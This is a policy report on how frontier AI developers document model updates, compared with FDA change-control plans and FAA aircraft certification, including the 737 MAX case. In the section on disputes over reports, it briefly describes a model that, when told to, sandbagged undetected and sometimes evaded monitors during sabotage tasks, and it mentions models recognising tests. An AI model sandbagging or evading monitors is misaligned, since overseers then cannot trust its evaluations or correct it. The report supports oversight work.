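| Cyber tests | Run on the final weights | Run on nearly finished versions |
| Self-improvement tests | All four rerun | None rerun |
| Effort setting | Given for some tests | Lowest for safety tests, highest for capability tests |
| Safeguards | Carried over from GPT-5 | Carried over from the July versions |

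Some reasons for the omissions are better than others. OpenAI skipped one of three biology tests for its Critical threshold because both models had already scored below the warning level on the other two, and under its majority rule the third result couldn't change the decision. That reason is sound for the decision itself, but the July version of Sol had scored 0.529 on the skipped test, not far below the warning level of 0.600, and a new score would have shown whether Sol was getting closer.

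OpenAI tested cyber skills on nearly finished versions because it had added no new training intended to improve those skills before the launch. That is a weaker reason, since training can have unintended effects, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery. A short rerun on the final weights would have shown whether those skills had changed.

The case for skipping the self-improvement tests is even weaker. OpenAI says that Sol's abilities were similar to the July version's on "several intelligence evaluations", but doesn't name the evaluations or give the scores. General benchmarks like these can miss a gain in one skill.

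OpenAI also concluded that the new models were below its Critical cyber threshold because they performed much like the July versions. But its table of simulated network attacks compares them with GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and omits the July versions. In that table, Sol passed 10 of the 12 scenarios with a result, while GPT-5.5 passed 12 of 13. To check the comparison behind OpenAI's conclusion, a reader has to look up the July card, where the tests may differ.

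Even so, the August report is a good example of how to document a minor update, because it gives OpenAI's reasons for leaving out a test, so outsiders can disagree with them.

### What the law requires, and when

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to a summary by TensorFeed, an AI news site, the report must describe the model's uses, restrictions and modalities (the kinds of data it handles, such as text or images). Large developers must also summarise the assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report if it includes all of this. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security.

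The main document under the EU code is the Model Report, which developers must give to the AI Office by the time a new model goes on the market. When developers update the report, they must give the office access within five business days of confirming the update. The update must include a changelog that describes how and why the report has changed, with a version number and a date.

A developer may deliver a report or an update up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The developer must immediately send an interim report with its justification for accepting the risks and any wider changes in the risk landscape. If the 15 days are added to the usual five, the AI Office could receive the full update four weeks after the developer confirmed it. M's developer releases a version every four weeks, so the office might get the details of one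 version on the day the next comes out.

Under the code, developers must publish a summary of the Model Report only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive information from it. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has been assessed.

M's developer could therefore lawfully publish no report on the June update. M used too little training compute to come under SB 53, and the developer might conclude that the June version counts as similarly safe under the EU code. That would be reasonable if the comparison were right, but outsiders couldn't check it.

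OpenAI also describes its duties slightly more loosely than the code does. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and will consider an update unnecessary if capabilities have not "materially" changed. The code's exception applies only if capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. An update that made a model more deceptive but no more capable would therefore qualify for OpenAI's exception but not the code's.

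### What only regulators see

The Model Report contains much of what outsiders would need to check a developer's conclusions. The AI Office receives it without redactions, unless national security law requires them. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must explain how it elicited the model's abilities and include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs. Because the examples are random, the developer can't pick only the ones that look good. They might show, for example, that M failed some cyber tasks because of a broken tool.

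The report also covers the developer's security measures, its plans for the model over the next six months and any available reports from outside evaluators. If the developer relies on the "similarly safe or safer" rule, it must justify this to the AI Office. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, and large developers must regularly send it summaries of the risks from using models internally.

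Developers have good reasons to keep some of this confidential. A transcript of a successful attack could help attackers, and a description of security measures could help someone steal the weights. But these reasons don't apply to the date of the last full assessment or a list of the tests a developer skipped. Publishing those would help readers judge an update and would give attackers very little help.

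### Disputes over missing and incomplete reports

In two cases from 2025, a company's label for a release determined when, or whether, the public got a report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, described that first release as experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. SB 53 now ties the duty to publish a report to deployment, so calling a release experimental should no longer justify a delay. A developer can still argue that a model is outside the law's definition or that a modification isn't substantial.

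More recent disputes have been about what the reports contain. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that the framework requires them only when a model can also operate independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the model's safety report. OpenAI therefore published its interpretation of the rule in the same report as its finding that the model had passed.

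The Midas Project made a broader complaint in September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. The group alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times this year, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May to comply with the law, sets out risk tiers from one to three. Its four categories of risk are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI has since released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, points out that the law lets companies write their own rules but requires them to follow those rules. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

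OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how the company's practices met legal requirements.

The missing tiers make little practical difference for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because the governance framework defines tiers two and three in nearly the same words as the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds. Readers can work out that Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical for cybersecurity, belongs in the top cyber tier. The omission matters much more for loss of control, which has no equivalent category in the Preparedness Framework. One requirement for tier two in that category is that a model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that when testers told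 the model to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without being caught and sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. Without a published tier, readers can't tell whether OpenAI considers that reliable evasion.

Whether OpenAI broke the law is less clear. Its governance framework commits it to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. The framework doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for each model, but it does say that OpenAI records the results of its assessments in the report that California's law calls a transparency report. If OpenAI assessed Astra's loss-of-control tier, leaving out the result is hard to reconcile with that statement. If it didn't, it needs a reason why the assessment wasn't appropriate or practicable. The Astra card's long discussion of alignment might count as the required summary,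 but California's Attorney General, who enforces the law, would have to decide that.

People also disagree about how much detail is enough. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi called OpenAI's card for the preview "a light read" that lacked much of what Anthropic includes. He still concluded from it that GPT-5.6 Sol was a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 but fell short of Anthropic's Mythos. A short update that specifies which earlier version it uses for comparison and explains every omission can be more useful than a long one that leaves readers to guess what has changed.

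### What an update notice should contain

A reader needs five pieces of information to judge an update, and M's developer could fit them on one page. The table shows what the developer might publish in June.

| Information | M's June notice |
|---|---|
| Reference version | The March weights, which had a full assessment |
| What changed | Further training on programming tasks; same tools, computing limit, safeguards and access rights |
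| What the developer retested, and at what settings | 200 cyber tasks, one attempt each, on the final weights, with refusals removed and at the March computing limit: 88 solved, up from 80; a rise of more than 8 percentage points ruled out |
| What it carried over, and why | Expert biology results from March, because the training included no biology and scores on automated biology questions had not risen by more than a margin set in advance |
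| What would reopen the assessment | Any result above 100 tasks, in a configuration on sale or a public scaffold; a confirmed failure of the cyber filter |

A developer that also compares a later version with the one just before it should label that comparison separately from the comparison with the reference version.

When a developer carries over a result, the notice should link to the original test, give its date and explain why the developer did not rerun it. Without a reason, "we did not rerun this test" could mean that the test was irrelevant, that it was too expensive or that the team ran out of time.

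A notice this short would take little time to write, because the developer already needs the information to decide whether to release the update. That answers developers who may object that they can't write a report for every release when releases come every few weeks. It is harder to answer the objection that critics could use a published limit against the company. OpenAI said in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card that it would investigate if its safety scores showed "more substantial deterioration", which leaves it free to decide later how much is substantial. M's developer would give up that freedom by publishing a limit. If someone then published a free scaffold with which M solved 110 tasks, anyone who had read the notice would know that the developer had to reopen its assessment.

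## How medical device regulators handle changes to approved products

A page like M's June notice shows outsiders what a developer decided, but the developer still decides alone which updates need a new assessment. American medical device makers also make that decision themselves at first, but they apply a legal test and keep records that inspectors can read. They can also ask their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to approve certain updates before developing them.

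### Which changes need a new submission

Many devices reach the US market through a premarket notification, or 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) before making a major change to the device's intended use or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, and the rule for changing them is broader. Any change that affects their safety or effectiveness normally requires a supplement to the original application.

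The word "significantly" causes the same trouble here as in AI rules, and the FDA acknowledges that manufacturers sometimes interpret it differently from its own staff. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) therefore takes manufacturers through a series of questions:

1. Does the manufacturer intend the change to affect safety or effectiveness significantly, for example by improving patients' results? If so, it probably needs a new 510(k).
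2. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, or only return the device to its cleared specifications? If so, the manufacturer can usually just document it.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious injury or death that the cleared device doesn't already control? If so, it probably needs a new 510(k).
4. Does the change call for new or different protection against such harm? If so, the answer is the same.
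5. Could the change significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? If so, the answer is again the same.

If the manufacturer gets through all five without needing a submission, it files its analysis and makes the change.

The manufacturer has to answer these questions before it tests the change. If the change could have a significant effect, the manufacturer must submit it even if the test results are good. If the manufacturer expects no such effect, it still tests the change, and it reconsiders the decision if a result is unexpected. This approach avoids the circularity in OpenAI's framework, which covers an incremental update only if the update proves unexpectedly capable. Under a rule like the FDA's, M's developer would have to reassess M after training it on cyber tasks, regardless of its scores.

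The FDA also recommends judging a software risk by its severity alone if nobody can estimate its probability. M's developer often cannot make that estimate. If it followed the advice strictly, it would have to do a full assessment of almost any update that might help with a cyberattack, which is probably too cautious for a company that releases a version every four weeks.

The manufacturer compares the device with the most recently cleared version each time it makes a change, so small changes are assessed together. The cleared version plays the same role as M's reference version.

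A manufacturer that decides a change doesn't need a submission must still record it, and FDA investigators can ask to see the records. Its next 510(k) should also describe earlier changes it made without a submission, if they concern anything a first submission would have covered. The FDA doesn't see most bug fixes when they happen, but it can check later whether the manufacturer judged them properly. M's developer could similarly record, for every update it doesn't fully reassess, why it thought skipping the full reassessment was safe.

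### Predetermined change control plans

These rules suit software that changes occasionally. A device that uses machine learning may improve every time its maker retrains it, and each retraining could need a new submission. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers plan such changes in advance, and in December 2022 Congress gave this approach a firm legal basis in section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a manufacturer does not need to submit another application for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has approved.

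The fuller text on the legal site CounselStack requires the device to be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't win approval for an unsafe device by promising to fix it later. The law also limits gradual drift. According to the U.S. Code, a company that wants to show that a new device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan.

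The FDA finalised its advice on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. Both versions recommend the same three parts, which FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains in detail:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a small number of specific changes that it can test. It states how often it expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will get the same update.
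- **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and tell users. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the original device and the last update. If a version fails and the fault lies in the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it.
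- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes might affect one another, and what they would do together.

A plan can't change a device's intended use. The FDA also thinks a plan generally shouldn't change the conditions or patients the device is meant for, because the agency would struggle to judge such changes in advance. In one of its hypothetical examples, a manufacturer's plan lets it extend skin-lesion software to other phones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. The manufacturer would need a new submission to use a heat-sensing camera, or to offer the software to patients instead of doctors.

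Another example is closer to the problem with frontier models. A manufacturer retrains software that detects when an intensive care patient is becoming unstable, and finds that the new version can also predict instability before it begins, which nobody had planned. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, and the FDA concludes that a new submission is needed.

That outcome depends largely on what the manufacturer wants to claim, because the FDA regulates devices according to their intended use. Claims are a poor trigger for reassessing M, because if an update made M much better at breaking into networks, the danger would be the same whether or not the developer mentioned it.

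The FDA can enforce a plan. A manufacturer that departs significantly from it will probably need a new submission, and selling the device without one can lead to seizure or a court order.

### One device's plan in practice

Imvaria's Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors use it alongside other evidence before deciding on invasive tests such as a biopsy. The FDA first authorised it in 2024, without a plan. On 30 June 2025, Imvaria applied to add one, and the FDA cleared it 130 days later, on 7 November.

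The plan allows three kinds of change, according to the FDA's clearance letter (2025). Imvaria may alter the model's architecture, train it on new data, or supplement the scan with information such as the patient's age, sex and lung function. Each new version must do at least about as well as before in the same kind of statistical tests Imvaria used for the original device. The main risk identified in the plan is that an update makes the device less accurate or reliable for some patients.

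*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first result. Several of the researchers work for Imvaria, including its chief executive. Version 2 adds age, sex and lung capacity as inputs, and uses the old model when these are missing. The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

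| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change, with 95% interval | Largest fall allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) | 10 points |
| Patients without the disease whom it correctly left unflagged | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) | 10 points |

Version 2 passed easily because both intervals stay well above −10. The improvement is less certain, since three more patients correctly identified and three fewer false alarms could be due to chance.

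The margin is also generous. With enough data, Imvaria could in principle release a version that missed almost a quarter of the cases that version 1 finds, since 10 points is about a quarter of 41. The requirement to meet the original study's targets again limits this loss somewhat and helps stop small losses from adding up over several updates.

More seriously, the plan reuses the original tests, including their faults. In FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the agency objected that the first study compared the device's sensitivity with a panel of experts but its specificity with a fixed target, in each case using the comparison that favoured the device. The agency also worried that scans from 2005 to 2018 might not represent modern ones. It still saw "a small probable benefit" and required a further study after the device went on sale. Version 2 was tested on the same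 old scans, so the test can't show how either version performs on new ones. M's developer would have the same problem if it kept using a cyber test that had been weak in March.

### How common the plans are, and the EU's version

Most AI devices still have no predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Of the 168 that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans at the end of that year, so the share may have risen since. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Other countries may follow, because an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for adopting such plans,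 according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The provider must repeat its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

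The two approaches differ mainly in who reviews the plan. FDA staff have to approve it, whereas providers of many high-risk systems in the EU carry out the conformity assessment themselves. In those cases, a provider could write a broad list of planned changes without approval from anyone outside the company. M falls under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no equivalent provision.

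### A draft plan for M

Suppose M's developer had written a plan in March, with the March weights as the reference version. It might have authorised four kinds of update in advance:

| Planned update | What the developer must show before release |
|---|---|
| Further training with no cyber or biology material | The 200 cyber tasks rule out a rise of 10 points or more since March; automated biology scores stay within a margin set in advance; 300 newly written jailbreaks all fail |
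| A higher computing limit | The developer tested M at that limit in March, and the result fits the safety justification |
| Edits to the system prompt | 300 newly written jailbreaks all fail |
| Repairs to the filter that don't involve training M | The same, including variants of the attack that exposed the fault |

Fibresolve's plan sets minimum scores on its tests to guard against a fall in performance. M's plan has to guard against a rise in dangerous skill as well as weaker safeguards, so its cyber test has a maximum allowed score.

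The June update would have passed the cyber test, because the task-by-task comparison ruled out a rise of more than about 8.3 points. If every update added 2 points and the standard error stayed the same, the plan would cover two updates. The third would bring that upper limit to 10.3 points, and the developer would have to do a full assessment. With a release every four weeks, the developer would do a full assessment every 12 weeks.

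Some changes would always fall outside the plan, including training on cyber or biology tasks, a new pre-training run, tools that add capabilities, fine-tuning by customers, and release of the weights. The developer would assess these through the ordinary process.

Any of the following would void the plan until the developer had completed a full assessment:

- M solves more than 100 of the cyber tasks, in a configuration on sale or in a public scaffold.
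- M solves one of the hardest tasks, which the March version never managed, and experts can't show that it was a fluke.
- Someone confirms that the cyber filter has failed.
- M recognises tests in a larger share of runs than the plan allows.
- Anyone finds a dangerous ability that the plan doesn't mention.
- Six months pass without a full assessment.

The developer could use the same list for the failure conditions that the EU code already requires.

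### Whether this can work for a general model

The FDA asks for a few specific changes that a manufacturer can test. "Further training" is much vaguer than a change such as adding a patient's age to a scan. Fibresolve gives one of two answers, "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", and doctors eventually learn which was right, whereas M can write a poem, a legal brief or a computer virus, and nobody can list everything that further training might teach it.

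M's developer can reply that the plan doesn't have to predict which abilities M will gain. It lists the harms to test for and treats any other dangerous ability as a reason to stop, much as the FDA did with the intensive care software. This reply is incomplete, because somebody has to notice the new ability first, and automated tests cover only the skills their designers thought of. The developer could add a few days of open-ended expert testing to every update, which would cost far less than a full assessment but would make the plan slower and less predictable.

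The FDA has not yet decided how to treat devices built on generative AI. In August, it published a discussion paper asking for advice on assessing their risks, evaluating them before sale and monitoring them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper received more than 500 comments with competing recommendations, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA's experience so far comes mostly from much narrower software, so it is weak evidence that advance approval would work for M.

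The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious its mistakes could be. This approach would transfer well to M, whose developer could allow itself fairly wide changes to a version that only drafts text, but very few to the personal agent that sends email and spends money.

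The FDA's enforcement would be harder to copy. A device maker can't loosen its plan without going back to the FDA, but M's developer could rewrite its own plan the same week an update failed. For the limits to bind the developer, an outside body would have to approve the plan and any changes to it.

Outside approval takes time, though. The FDA needed 130 days to clear the plan for Fibresolve, which does one job. M's plan might last only 12 weeks (84 days) before a full assessment was due. If the developer then needed a new plan too, the old one would run out long before a regulator finished reviewing its replacement. A regulator could avoid this by approving the tests and limits once and letting each full assessment set a new reference version. The regulator would then depend on the developer's own assessments, so it would need the power to inspect them afterwards, as the FDA can inspect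 a manufacturer's records.

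## How aviation regulators handle changes to certified aircraft

Aviation regulators mostly judge changes to an aircraft one at a time, whereas the FDA can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Aviation regulators can also order repairs to every aircraft of a type already in service. This system failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, after Boeing expanded one of the aircraft's automatic functions late in development.

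### Type certificates and classes of change

Before a manufacturer can sell a new kind of airliner in the US, it must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets airworthiness standards. The FAA then issues a type certificate for that design. As Peri explains in *Shop Talk*, the "type design" includes the drawings and specifications that define the aircraft's configuration. The type design is a fixed baseline, much like M's reference version with its tools, settings and safeguards.

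The federal regulations in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* classify changes as minor or major and give extra weight to "significant" ones. A separate rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, covers the largest changes.

| Change | Test | What the manufacturer must do | Similar change to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | No appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness | Follow a method the FAA accepts, which may let it make the change before sending data | Moving M to faster servers that give the same answers |
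| Major | Any other change | Send the FAA data and show that the change and the areas it affects meet the standards | Further training |
| Significant | The FAA finds it significant, for example because it invalidates assumptions behind the original certificate | Usually meet current standards instead of older ones | Fine-tuning by customers, if the developer had assumed nobody could train M |
| Needs a new certificate | So extensive that the FAA must investigate the design almost completely | Apply for a new type certificate | A new pre-training run |

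"Appreciable" is no more precise than "material" or "substantial". In 2010, AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* reported that a trade association for parts makers thought the FAA's draft guidance on minor and major changes would add to the uncertainty.

The regulations classify a change's effects on noise, emissions and fuel efficiency separately from its effect on safety. A change that is minor for safety still counts as an "acoustical change" if it may make the aircraft louder. M's developer already judges cyber and biological risks separately, so it could likewise require a test if a change might plausibly increase either one.

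The changed product rule, section 21.101, determines which standards a modified aircraft has to meet. Manufacturers were designing fewer completely new aircraft and making more changes to approved ones, as the FAA observed when it adopted the rule in 2000. Small changes had accumulated until some aircraft differed significantly from the originals, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013). Under the rule, the change and the areas it affects must normally meet the standards in force on the date of the application. A manufacturer may use older standards in three cases:

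- The FAA finds that the change isn't significant, after considering it together with earlier relevant changes.
- The change doesn't affect the area in question.
- Meeting the newer standard would add little to safety or would be impractical.

An application to change an airliner is valid for five years. If the manufacturer takes longer, it has to file a new application or choose a later application date, and the change may then have to meet newer standards. M's developer could likewise test each update with the best current tests, even if the March version passed easier ones.

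The FAA can also write special conditions for a novel feature that existing standards don't cover. In June 2026 it published special conditions for a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757-200, according to ARSA (2026), a trade association for repair stations. The modification lets outside networks connect to electronic systems that were previously isolated. Like giving M access to email, this increases what an attacker could reach, even though it doesn't improve how the aircraft flies.

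### Tracing a change through software

Most airborne software follows a standard called DO-178C. Engineers first assign the software one of five levels, depending on how serious a failure would be. At the more critical levels, they link each requirement to more detailed requirements, then to the code that implements them and the tests that check it. These links let engineers work out what a change might affect, in a process called change impact analysis:

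1. They identify the released version they are starting from and list the faults to correct and the functions to add. The FAA's *AC 00-69* (2017) recommends summarising the effects of the changes too.
2. They check whether the software's level, development tools or processes have changed. A new version of a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, can change the result even if nobody edits the code.
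3. They follow the links from each changed requirement or piece of code, and look for other parts that use the same data, memory or processing time.
4. They write tests for new behaviour and rerun the existing tests for everything the change could affect.

Suppose engineers raise the fuel level that triggers a warning. The links lead to one function and 12 tests. The cockpit display and flight recorder also use this function's output, which adds 30 more tests. The engineers can rerun these 42 tests and explain why the results of several thousand others still hold.

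The AIA (2022), a trade association for aerospace manufacturers, says this kind of analysis is well established for software and electronic hardware, but argues that engineers must also consider how changes affect cybersecurity. A more basic limit is that software can pass every test and still cause a crash if a new requirement is itself dangerous.

### Airworthiness directives

An aircraft can need reassessment even if nobody has changed it. The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and believes others of the same design probably have it or will develop it. Operators must inspect, repair or restrict their aircraft as the directive specifies. A directive can cover every aircraft of a model, as the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Dassault Aviation Airplanes* (2025) did for the Falcon 7X. Only the regulator can issue a directive, but manufacturers,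 airlines and investigators can supply the evidence.

If the FAA decides the design must change, the manufacturer must submit a correction on request. Once the FAA approves it, the manufacturer must give the details to all operators. Operators can sometimes propose another way to remove the danger. *NPA 2025-02(C)* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes who may apply for such an alternative in Europe.

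Ordinary directives take months. In June 2026 the FAA proposed one for certain Rolls-Royce engine blades and allowed 45 days for comments. A final directive usually takes a few more weeks to come into force. ARSA (2026) lists directives published on 2 February, including one for Embraer aircraft that took effect after 15 days and others for Airbus and Boeing aircraft that took effect after 35. Regulators in different countries may also act at different times. EASA extended a directive on the Airbus A350 to more aircraft in November 2024, and the FAA (2025) proposed its own version 160 days later.

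In an emergency, the FAA can skip the comment period and send a directive straight to operators, who must comply once they receive it. It did this after the first 737 MAX crash.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the original 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to the same type certificate. The MAX had larger engines mounted higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing compensated with a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

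Boeing originally designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after flight tests had revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, Boeing removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could now activate MCAS, and the system could activate again after the pilots had corrected its movement of the stabiliser.

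The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the expansion, but that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing it. Key FAA engineers, and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed, told the inspector general they had not known about it. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA's training staff to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those staff. A jury acquitted one of the two, the chief technical pilot, in 2022.

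Boeing had commercial reasons to play down MCAS. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training. The committee also found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS as part of an existing function, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training.

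Nobody reassessed MCAS as a whole after its function was expanded. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found in 2019 that the documents Boeing gave the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Separate groups had each received only part of the information, so the effect on the whole aircraft was hard to see. The changed product rule did little to correct this, because it focuses on the change and the areas the change affects.

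Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause this, so pilots didn't face the other alarms the fault would set off. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a 2012 simulation and had considered the result catastrophic.

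On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to unwanted stabiliser movement, but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. That December, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

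The second crash, on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX went down after another false reading activated MCAS. American investigators later objected that Ethiopia's final report did not adequately cover the crew's performance, but they agreed that MCAS had contributed to the crash. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

The grounding lasted 20 months in the US. Before flights could resume, the FAA required new software that compared both angle sensors, limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle became too steep, and always left pilots enough control to override it. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots.

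In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The law limits what the FAA can delegate to manufacturers' staff before the agency has checked the manufacturers' assumptions about how pilots will react. It also required the FAA to start work on rules for evaluating changes from the perspective of the whole aircraft. But the version of section 21.101 in force in August 2026 still applied to "the change and areas affected by the change". According to eCFR, the section had been amended only once since the law passed, to add fuel efficiency standards.

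### Proposals for machine learning in aircraft

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed while in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A company may collect flight data and retrain a learned system, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. The FAA accepts that this limits how often companies can release updates. It wants assurance methods to include checks proportionate to each revision, but the roadmap doesn't specify how much of the original assurance work an update must repeat.

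Regulators can't approve every version of an AI that keeps learning in use ("learning AI"), so they would have to establish that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA treats this as a research problem. AIA likewise expects current certification methods to suit most AI that is fixed after training ("learned AI"), but not learning AI. M counts as learned AI as long as its weights stay fixed between releases.

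Even fixed AI breaks the chain of links that change impact analysis depends on. Engineers can state what a neural network should do, but they can't derive a requirement for each weight or trace each weight back to one. The FAA suggests extensive tests of the component, the system and the whole aircraft. It is also studying an approach that requires developers to argue for three properties:

- **Intent:** they have correctly defined what the system should do.
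- **Correctness:** it does that under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm.

The FAA considers innocuity the hardest property to establish, and M's developer has the same difficulty. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a July 2026 report, applies the approach to a system at the most critical assurance level.

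SAE International and EUROCAE are still drafting an international standard for machine learning in aircraft. According to slides on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service. It excludes functions whose failure could be "hazardous" or "catastrophic", the two most serious categories. The organisations planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE now gives a target of 31 December.

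EASA is further along with formal rules. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In June 2026, it released a draft concept paper that also covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA (2026) warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and expects developers to control versions and monitor performance in service.

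According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the concept paper mainly replaces tracing with a precise description of the conditions in which a system may operate. For example, a developer might specify the runways, weather and lighting in which a camera system must recognise a runway. Retraining could still change the system's behaviour, but the developer would know which conditions to test again. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA gives only limited guidance on connecting these conditions to the network. The method is much less useful for M because users can ask it almost anything. EASA's paper covers language models used for specific tasks, but mefby reports that it places artificial general intelligence beyond what regulators can currently certify.

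### Applying aviation's methods to M

Change impact analysis would work for much of the software around M. If the developer changes the program that records customers' payments, it can trace the links between requirements, code and tests to find what to recheck. But it can't use those links to predict how M will respond to a new system prompt or tool.

The method does not work for the weights, because further training usually changes many of them slightly, and no weight belongs to one skill as a line of code belongs to one requirement. Some training methods change only a small set of added weights, but M uses these for every answer, so any behaviour could still change. Aviation's exemption for unaffected areas would therefore rarely apply to a retrained model, so M's June notice rightly supported its carried-over biology result with new test scores.

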